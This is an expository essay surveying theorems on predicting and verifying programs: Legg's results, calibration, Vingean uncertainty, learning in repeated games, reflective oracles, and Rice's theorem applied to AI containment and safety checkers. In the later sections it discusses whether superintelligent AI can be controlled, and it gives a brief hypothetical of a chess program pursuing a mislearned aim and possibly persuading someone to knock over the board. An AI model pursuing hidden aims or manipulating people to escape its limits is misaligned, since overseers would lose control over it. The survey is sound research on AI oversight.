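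Legg's last theorem applies to any set of axioms that proves no false statements about predictors. Once n exceeds some number m, the axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity n. If they could, a short program could go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n bits to specify n, yet it would print something with a complexity of about n, which is impossible for large n. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

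Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. That is 125 bytes, shorter than many text messages. But the theorem only covers proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, so it doesn't rule out a proof that a predictor works on one particular B.

### Simple predictors of complex sequences

A simple A can predict some extremely complex Bs. Legg's first example is a long random string followed by 0s forever. The whole sequence is at least about as complex as the random string, but a predictor that always answers 0 will learn it.

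That example may look like a trick, since the complicated part is over before the predictor succeeds. Legg gives a better example, in which a random string repeats forever. Suppose B tosses a coin a million times, records the results and plays them back in an endless loop. The complexity of the sequence is about a million bits. A program of a few lines can predict it by finding the shortest repeating pattern that fits the output so far and assuming that the pattern will continue. After two full passes through the loop, it makes no more mistakes. The predictor needs enough memory to store the million results, but its program doesn't have to contain them, because B supplies them.

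How hard B is to predict therefore depends on how much information A needs from B's program and cannot learn by watching B. A long program does not by itself make B hard to predict.

Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs a computable predictor whose average rate of error, on every sequence, ends up no worse than that of any primitive-recursive predictor. A primitive-recursive program may only use loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so it always finishes. A computable list can cover exactly this class of programs, but not the class of all programs that always finish. Leshem's predictor goes through the list of primitive-recursive predictors, adding predictor number e (counting from 0) to a weighted average at step e(e + 1)/2, so it is using 101 of them by step 5,050.

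The combined predictor can do much better than any of the forecasters it combines. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run. If these forecasters are listed in a suitable order, the combined predictor's error rate on the same sequence falls towards zero.

Leshem also connects error rates to complexity. Anyone with a predictor and a list of its mistakes can reconstruct the sequence, so a low error rate implies that the sequence has a short description. With an error rate of 11 per cent, the list takes about half a bit for each bit of the sequence, so the sequence's complexity can't exceed about half a bit per bit in the long run. No program can therefore predict a sequence whose complexity stays close to one bit per bit. B can produce such a sequence if its behaviour depends on random events, but not if it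 is a fixed program without outside input, because the program's length becomes negligible compared with its output.

### Forecasts in the form of probabilities

One wet day doesn't refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls forecasters well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time in the long run. He proved that forecasters who consistently update their beliefs by the rules of probability will expect to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and Dawid, in a comment on that paper, showed that no forecasting system is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

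Belot (2013) uses an example about snow to explain the proof in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. Suppose it snows on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50 per cent. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster uses a computer program, another program can generate this weather.

Dawid pointed out that any computable forecaster of this consistent kind gives such sequences a total probability of zero, so they are negligible by its standards. Belot replies that they are typical in the topological sense. He imagines two players who take turns adding bits to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can keep adding enough bits to ruin the forecaster's record again, which prevents calibration. Both claims are correct under their own definitions of how common a sequence is, but neither definition describes how people build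 actual systems.

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can do better by choosing forecasts at random. This requires that the weather cannot depend on the number drawn that day. Belot notes that if it can, randomising makes no difference.

Calibration also limits what greater intelligence can add. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that two forecasters who use the same information and meet a sufficiently strict standard of calibration must eventually give the same forecasts. A more intelligent forecaster may still reach those forecasts sooner, or know more.

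### Would a successful predictor have to be as intelligent as B?

These theorems are about complexity, which is different from intelligence. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, though it would take far too long to run. There is a separate, informal argument about intelligence.

The idea that you can't fully predict something more intelligent than yourself goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his editor's rejection: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, and others developed the idea using Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you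 could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the conclusion to domains too complicated for perfect play.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a general proof by contradiction, with the following steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
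3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what such a system will do, though he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he uses the proof as one step in an argument that people cannot control advanced AI.

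Someone who can predict a system's decisions can make the same decisions only if the predictions come in time. A reader commenting on Arbital objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves, only much more slowly. If the program examines 100 million positions a second and a person needs a minute for each, retracing one second of its search would take the person about 190 years. The argument therefore rules out only prediction within the time allowed for a move. It also assumes that the predictor has no machine to help. An engineer with a second copy of B, the same inputs and the same random numbers can run the copy first to see what B will do. This is consistent with the argument, because the engineer and the copy together are as capable as B.

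Making the same decisions as B also doesn't always require being as intelligent as B. A child who knows the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses can play it as well as a supercomputer without being as good at everything else. In chess, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move with certainty when it has only one legal move. The argument applies to someone who can predict all of B's decisions, including those in which B's greater intelligence makes a difference.

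Brcic and Yampolskiy concede much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They question the definition of "superhuman", classify the proof as not rigorous, and note that it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough. They leave open how good a prediction would have to be.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay published online, tries to make the argument more precise. It describes intelligent systems as having better models of their surroundings, and argues that a system cannot predict the actions of one with a better model than its own. That doesn't follow, because predicting an action rarely requires the whole model behind it. A meteorologist knows far more about clouds than her neighbour, but the neighbour can still predict that she will take an umbrella when it is pouring.

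### Forecasting the winner without the moves

People can often predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either player in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to riding to the airport with a friend who is driving through an unfamiliar city, when he cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving.

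A thought experiment on Arbital shows that a forecast of the result of a chess game doesn't come from forecasts of the individual moves. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both players, but you expect RandomBlue to play much worse. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has seen something you missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it picked a bad move by chance and expect to win sooner.

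The accuracy of forecasts like this is limited by how well you know B's aims and abilities. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by just 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Knowing that both sides wanted to win would not have been enough to predict the winner. It is far easier to forecast that a beginner would lose to either of them.

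Moves are also partly predictable. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, Regan describes a model that gives each possible move a probability based on the player's rating and how good the move is compared with the alternatives. He uses it to estimate how often a player should choose the moves a computer ranks highest. But the model relies on a computer to judge the moves, so it is not an example of a weaker player predicting a stronger one without help.

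### Which forecasts a controller needs

Controlling a system doesn't require predicting its every action. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat. The householder can predict the temperature months ahead but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

Being able to predict the result doesn't mean being able to control it. A beginner playing Deep Blue can confidently predict that they will lose. The prediction helps A only if A wants the result B is aiming for, or can act on the prediction, for example by refusing to play.

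If A also wants to limit how B reaches a goal, A must predict B's methods as well as the outcome, though not necessarily every step. For example, a passenger who wants to reach the airport without breaking the speed limit must also predict whether the driver will speed. Yampolskiy stresses that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and he thinks most of them are unsafe.

Forecasts based on B's aims become riskier as B becomes more capable. The essay on AI alignment argues that a small error about a system's aims does more harm if the system is very good at achieving them. Suppose a chess program's designers think it aims to win, but it has learned to aim for capturing pieces. A weak version might look normal, since players who capture more pieces usually win. A strong version could pass up a quick checkmate to capture the remaining pieces first.

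Other forecasts rely on what B cannot do and don't require knowing its aims. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures even after machines become more intelligent than people. A forecast can also ignore detail. Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied grids of cells that change by simple rules and found that the large-scale pattern can be predictable even when there is no short cut to calculating what each cell will do.

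Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. This forecast is reliable because the program can only choose moves. If it could also send messages, the beginner would have to consider whether it might persuade someone to knock the board over.

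## Can two rational players learn to predict each other?

In the game of matching pennies, two players, A and B, each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. Each player privately tries to predict the other's choice and knows that the other is doing the same.

If A always played heads, B would play tails and win every time. No pair of definite choices is stable, because whoever loses would rather have shown the other side. A player can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. If both players toss their pennies fairly, neither can gain by doing anything else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss fairly.

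Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, so game theorists ask players to predict only the probabilities of each other's moves. By that standard, two players who toss fair coins predict each other perfectly if each expects the other's coin to land heads with probability one half. It is harder to explain how players who don't know each other's strategies could learn to make such forecasts by playing the same game repeatedly. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible history of play.

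### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which two rational players will learn to predict each other in a repeated game. Each player starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using, updates these beliefs by the rules of probability after each round, and plays a best reply to them. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, then both will eventually forecast accurately, and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

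The inequality behind Solomonoff's predictor shows why the forecasts improve. If A gives B's true strategy a probability of one in a million, A's total log loss can exceed that of someone who knows the strategy by at most about 20 bits, however long the game lasts, so A can't keep making much worse forecasts. Once both players forecast accurately and reply as well as possible to their forecasts, they are close to equilibrium by definition.

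One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect for good, or do so sooner if their opponent defects first. If A thinks B will very probably defect in round 50, A's best reply may be to defect in round 49. B's beliefs already allow for this, because it is a strategy of the same kind.

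The theorem applies only to games that never end. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee anything close to equilibrium in a game with a large but finite number of rounds.

### Why cautious beliefs can leave out the truth

Nachbar points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996, final version 1997) that no beliefs can prepare a player for every opponent, because for any way of forecasting there is an opponent who does the opposite of the forecast, like the snow in Belot's example. So a player's beliefs have to leave out some strategies, and the opponent's real strategy may be one of them.

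Suppose both players are sure the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and at first consider every value equally likely. If B has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds, A puts the chance of another head at 7/12. A wants to match, so A plays heads for certain. If B then shows four tails in a row, A's estimate drops to 7/16 and A switches to tails for certain. A's probability of playing heads therefore changes, although B is sure it is fixed. A makes the same mistake about B. Nachbar (2003) comments in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one.

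Nachbar proves that many other sets of strategies have this problem, such as all strategies that look back at no more than the last ten rounds, or all strategies that a program can carry out. B can counter any definite strategy s that A plays from such a set by working out what s will play and showing the opposite side, which wins every round. This counter-strategy is only a trivial variation on s, so a set that does not favour particular outcomes should contain it too. If A's beliefs allow A to learn to predict the counter-strategy, A will see that s keeps losing and will stop playing it, so s was not a best reply to A's beliefs.

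Randomising does not help, because a mixed strategy is a best reply only if each definite strategy it might select is also a best reply. The 2003 paper extends the result to players who randomise and accept nearly best replies, and calls the counter-strategy the "evil twin" of s.

Nachbar concludes only that caution cannot guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail or is even likely to. Players may happen to start with compatible beliefs, but then much of the agreement that learning is meant to explain exists before the first round.

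### Private tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, obtained a stronger result by making the players uncertain about each other's payoffs. They placed no restrictions on what the players believe or how the players learn from the moves they see. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
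|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it. These values are drawn at random from a continuous interval before the first round and never change.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and tails is next. A forecasts tails and plays tails to match. But if B is a good forecaster, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. Two good forecasters can't both play a definite side, because one of them would see a better move. At least one must be randomising, and a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff.

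Exact equality is very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that buying anything costs B 1 unit of satisfaction, a coke is worth 1 and a bag of chips is worth 1.1. If B expects A to play heads with probability p, then

value of heads to B = −p + 1.1 (1 − p)

value of tails to B = p − (1 − p).

The two are equal only if p is 21/41, or about 0.512195. With a forecast of 0.512, B would play heads for certain.

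B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. It does not depend on B's own tastes, which carry no information about A because the two players' tastes are drawn independently. There are 4¹⁰ possible histories after ten rounds, so B has at most 1,048,576 possible forecasts for round 11. B's tastes come from a continuum, so the probability that they exactly fit one of about a million values is zero, and it remains zero when all the later rounds are included. So with probability one, neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast. The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

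### The theorem for patient players

Foster and Young extend the result to players who also care about later rounds. They first define what it means to learn to predict. In round t, let p_t be A's forecast of the probability that B will play heads, and let q_t be the probability B is really using. A learns to predict if the average squared error goes to zero:

(1/T) × [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_T − q_T)²] → 0 as T grows.

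Under this definition, players can keep making bad forecasts if the bad ones become rare enough. A player who is wrong by one half in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise right, learns to predict, but one who is wrong by one half in every hundredth round does not, because the average squared error stays near 0.0025.

The theorem starts from a two-player game with finitely many actions, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Each payoff is then changed by a small random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2. The players are perfectly rational, can have any degree of patience, and learn only from the moves they see. If λ is small enough, then for almost all draws of the payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium.

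The argument about a single round does not cover patient players, who might respond to each other's moves in definite, sometimes predictable patterns. If both players learned to predict, there would be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecast almost perfectly. During that stretch neither can expect to win much, since each can secure roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's winnings are roughly the other's losses. If either player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it and win the round. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch.

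A must then be indifferent between playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, any increase in A's payoffs for heads makes heads more attractive, so A is indifferent at no more than one level of those payoffs. The probability of drawing exactly that level is zero.

Foster and Young's 1999 working paper claims in its abstract that forecasts are bad "in almost every time period", while the published abstract claims this only for "a positive fraction of the time". The stronger claim is right for players who care only about the current round. For patient players, the theorem shows only that the average error does not go to zero, so long runs of good forecasts are still possible. The published wording is therefore more reliable.

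The theorem also requires players who act on the slightest difference in payoff. In matching pennies with stakes of 1 and a λ of 0.01, a player who tosses a fair coin against another coin-tosser gives up at most 0.005 a round. Two players who don't mind losing that much, and who expect each other to toss coins, predict each other perfectly. But Nachbar's later theorem shows that cautious players who accept nearly best replies are not guaranteed to acquire those beliefs.

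### What an onlooker can predict

An onlooker may predict play much better than the players do. Suppose each player uses the share of heads the other has shown so far as the forecast for the next round, then plays a best reply to it. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach the equilibrium. An onlooker should therefore be able to predict the share of heads over the next thousand rounds well.

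The players keep forecasting a probability near one half even though the other's next move is definite. Each forecast is therefore off by about one half, and the average squared error is about 0.25. Yet the forecasts are well calibrated, since about half of the moves they call fifty-fifty turn out to be heads. An onlooker who knew both players' preferences and forecasting methods could calculate every move in advance, as long as the players didn't learn the results.

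### When only rational play has to be learnable

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's condition for learning is too strong. Nachbar requires players to be able to learn every strategy in a broad set, including strategies that no rational opponent would use. Norman requires only that they can learn the play that results when both sides reply well to their beliefs.

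The difference matters in games where the players gain by coordinating. Suppose that a phone call drops and each person can either ring back or wait. If both ring, both get an engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. The evil twin of someone who always rings also always rings, so the two never talk. A rational opponent who had learned this would wait instead, so players don't need beliefs that could cope with the evil twin. Norman shows that rational players can learn an equilibrium in many games of this kind. His examples include players with short memories and players who believe in strict reciprocity.

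In matching pennies, by contrast, the evil twin wins every round and acts rationally. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius", and his change does not remove the impossibility in this game.

### Reflective oracles

If two programs play matching pennies and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither will ever finish. Lewis and Richardson raised this problem about a predictor and a chooser with unlimited time. A halting oracle does not help, because it can't answer questions about programs that consult it.

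*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it. A program can ask the oracle whether a program M, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

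A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then a would be 1 and 1 − a would be 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − a were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then a would be 0 and 1 − a would be 1, also a contradiction.
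- If 1 − a is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and a = 1/2 fits.

The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and the program outputs each digit half the time. A program that asked the same question about 0.3 and reversed the answer would get yes 70 per cent of the time and output 1 the other 30 per cent. Such programs can't prove the oracle wrong, but its answers don't reveal what they will output on a given run.

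The same reasoning produces the equilibrium of matching pennies, where A wants to match B and B wants to differ. A's program queries the oracle on whether B is more likely than not to play heads, and plays heads if the answer is yes. B's program queries it on whether A is more likely than not to play tails, and also plays heads if the answer is yes. If B were more likely to play heads, A would play heads for certain and B would then play tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that B is more likely to play tails leads to a similar contradiction, so B must play heads exactly half the time, and so must A. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players built in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads them to play it.

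### A large class with a grain of truth

These programs know each other's code. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles for players who don't know each other's strategies. The paper's class of strategies contains every strategy that a coin-tossing program could carry out with access to one shared reflective oracle, including all those that ordinary programs can carry out.

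Some programs on the list never finish choosing a move. The oracle supplies the missing probabilities, so every program still yields a complete strategy. A program in the class can combine all these strategies into a single forecast, much as Solomonoff's method combines predictors. Another program in the class can play a best reply to that forecast. Each player's beliefs therefore give some weight to the strategy the other is using, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that players in any computable repeated game will come close to equilibrium.

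Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know which game they are in. These players use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

The result does not contradict Nachbar's, because one of his conditions fails. He requires that for every mixed strategy in the set, the set also contains a definite strategy that makes only moves the mixed one might make. Wyeth and colleagues describe a mixed strategy that does the opposite of the first program on their list in round 1, of the second in round 2, and so on. Every definite strategy in the set is somewhere on that list, and in the round that matches its position it makes a move that the mixed strategy never makes.

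Foster and Young's theorem also remains true, since it concerns payoffs drawn from all the real numbers in an interval. Only countably many payoffs can appear in computable games, and together they have probability zero in that draw. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs to fit the payoffs, which Foster and Young's players cannot do. If a bag of chips is worth 1.1 to B, the oracle can bring B's forecast to exactly 21/41, so that B is indifferent and willing to randomise.

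### What "limit-computable" costs

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can simulate another program, output "runs on" at first, and switch to "halts" if the simulated program stops. The output changes at most once and ends up right, but if it is still "runs on" after a billion steps, nobody knows whether it is final. Players with a deadline would have to act on such guesses, and the theorems do not cover how well they would do.

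The players must also share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The phone example has one equilibrium in which the first person rings back and another in which the second does. If each person's oracle supported the equilibrium in which that person rings, both would ring and get an engaged tone. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle may be more reasonable for members of the same culture.

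### Equal players

None of these theorems requires one player to be more capable than the other. Foster and Young's players are both perfectly rational, and more computing power would not help them, because each player learns only from the moves of an opponent who is reacting to that player's moves. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of them fails to predict the other. If player A found out player B's preferences and forecasting method, A could calculate B's next move in every round while B kept forecasting badly.

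Even then, B could choose by tossing a fair coin, which would stop A from winning more than half the rounds on average. This works however intelligent A is, provided that A has to choose before seeing how the coin lands.

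## Can any procedure decide in advance whether a program is safe?

No procedure can read every possible program and always report, correctly and in finite time, whether it is safe. This is a result in computability theory, and it holds even though checking a program before running it seems easier than playing matching pennies, where each player has to predict an opponent who is also predicting them. The checker can read the code, and the code doesn't react to the checker. The reason no such procedure exists has very little to do with safety.

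### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. A property of what a program computes, such as "never answers with a negative number", depends only on whether the program gives an output for each input and what that output is. The theorem doesn't cover "has at most 100 instructions", which is a property of the code itself and can be decided by counting.

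The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out in an appendix. Let P be the property, and consider a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose it lacks P. (If it has P, apply the argument to the property of lacking P, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other.) Because P is non-trivial, some program q has it. To find out whether a program T halts on input I, write a new program N that does the following:

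1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. If that ever finishes, do whatever q would do with N's own input.

If T halts, N gives the same outputs as q, so N has P. If T never halts, N never reaches the second step and runs forever on every input, so N lacks P. Anyone who could decide whether N has P could therefore decide whether T halts.

Suppose a program N first searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and runs a correct tax calculator only if it finds one. To decide whether N always gives the right tax bill, an inspector would have to settle the conjecture, though a sensible inspector would reject N without doing so.

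### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same construction to harm. They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people, and "false" otherwise. D stands for the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), disables R if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if Harm returns "false".

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that hurts people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm hurts people if and only if T halts on I. A program that computed Harm for all R and D could be applied to HaltHarm to determine whether T halts on I. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can compute Harm for all R and D.

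The proof requires that running T harms nobody, because otherwise HaltHarm might do damage before T had finished. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by noting that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. Their proof that containment is impossible therefore assumes that isolation works. It rules out a procedure that always decides correctly which programs to release. Under their definition of "containable", a control strategy must stop a program when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise, so never switching an AI on does not count as containing it.

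The theorem covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every possible input to such a machine, and that R's language contains HarmHumans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable and that, at best, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful.

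The paper illustrates how hard such judgements can be with busy beavers, machines that print as many symbols as possible for their number of states and then halt. When it was written, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to prove run forever. The paper argues that a superintelligence could reasonably be assumed to be harder to judge than these machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which needed special arguments for the hardest ones. But a bigger program isn't always harder to judge. If nothing in a million-line program can affect anything outside the computer, showing that it is harmless is easier than showing that some five-state machines never halt.

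### Choosing which program to build

The month after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the theorem but objects that engineers work with particular programs, which they have chosen to build. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is fully predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

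The assumption about superintelligence is meant to block this reply. If the engineers choose to build HaltHarm, they have a single fixed program, but no procedure can tell for every input whether it will hurt someone, because the input can contain any other program. Choosing R therefore doesn't help if R will run whatever program D describes. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and CSER does not think this makes people unpredictable in principle.

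The assumption is too weak to support the conclusion, so CSER could have gone further. A program called Show, in contrast to HaltHarm, runs T on I and then displays "finished". Show can simulate every Turing machine on every input. Its language may contain HarmHumans, but Show never calls that function. By the proof's premise, running T hurts nobody, so Show is harmless on every input. For the question of harm to be undecidable, R must also let the result of an outside computation, run without any time limit, determine whether R does harm.

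The same gap affects *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026), which argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Show does behave that way, since no procedure can tell for every input whether "finished" will appear, but it is easy to decide whether Show will hurt anyone.

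Most useful systems are more complex than Show. AI agents write programs, run them and act on the results, and Alfonseca and colleagues would say that a machine for dealing with epidemics or poverty has to work in this way. The halting theorem can still apply to such an agent when each computation has a time limit, because an agent that remembers its results can build one endless computation out of many short ones. The theorem no longer applies if the agent's whole run has a fixed limit, but the agent may still be very hard to predict. CSER claims only that prediction is possible in principle, and it describes the unintended consequences of complex programs as "a great potential source of risk".

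### Checkers that refuse some safe programs

A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, and complete if it passes every safe one. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can be both and always give an answer. But a checker can easily be sound if it may refuse some safe programs. The crudest version refuses any program whose code mentions HarmHumans. It passes Show and refuses HaltHarm, even when T never halts and HaltHarm would be harmless. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because a refused program may still be safe.

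Alfonseca and colleagues' "positive error rate" therefore need not include any harmful program that gets through. All the errors can be false alarms.

A more generous checker passes every program that comes with a valid proof of its safety. Suppose a program controls the heating in a house. Its target temperature starts at 20 degrees and is always a whole number. Once a minute, the program reads a sensor. If the room is too cold and the target is below 25, it raises the target by 1. If the room is too warm and the target is above 15, it lowers the target by 1. The program runs forever, and the number of possible sequences of readings is infinite. Yet a short proof shows that the target never leaves the range from 15 to 25:

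- It starts inside the range.
- The program raises it only from 24 or less, so the new target is at most 25.
- The program lowers it only from 16 or more, so the new target is at least 15.

So if the target is inside the range one minute, it is still inside the range the next. The proof doesn't require simulating the program or checking any particular reading.

CSER mentions that researchers have used such methods to guarantee that an operating system works as intended. The best-known case is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. They succeeded in large part because they wrote the code with the proof in mind. The proof assumes that the hardware works, and it can't show that the specification describes the right behavior.

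Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given set of axioms. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the axioms and call HarmHumans if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but the axioms cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. Little is lost by refusing to run this program, but the worry is that a checker would also refuse every AI capable enough to be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues believe that formal verification covers too narrow a class of programs to help with superintelligence. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, and Rice's theorem doesn't support it.

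### Machines that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also want engineers to pick a class of systems that they can check. They assume that someone has already written a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI would satisfy J on every input. But an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. If its input is L bits long, one could run the network on all 2^L inputs and check every output with J.

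That settles the question only in principle. Testing every possible 100-bit input at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter. The network computes its output, the judge checks it, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns is then acceptable, and nobody has to predict what the network will do. They admit that writing the judge is the hard part, and that stock answers may make the system less useful.

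Loops can destroy the guarantee, because the judge can't inspect an output that never arrives. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, and an agent calls such a model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also propose a reward that shrinks with time, until continuing loses more reward than any result could add, and say that this guarantees halting. The shrinking reward is much weaker than a counter, because it gives a reason to stop only to a system that maximises the reward, and training may leave a system with some other aim.

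Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives an unacceptable answer if T has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. The program always halts, but its answers are acceptable on every input if and only if T never halts, so no procedure can decide whether every program of this kind is aligned. The neural network avoids the problem because its inputs have a fixed length. Even then, as Melo and colleagues stress, the check may well find that the system is not aligned.

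### One finite system and all finite systems

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects and the relations between them. A computer's memory cells over a limited period form one such structure. You can check whether a statement is true of one finite structure by going through all the cases, but Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it is true of all finite structures.

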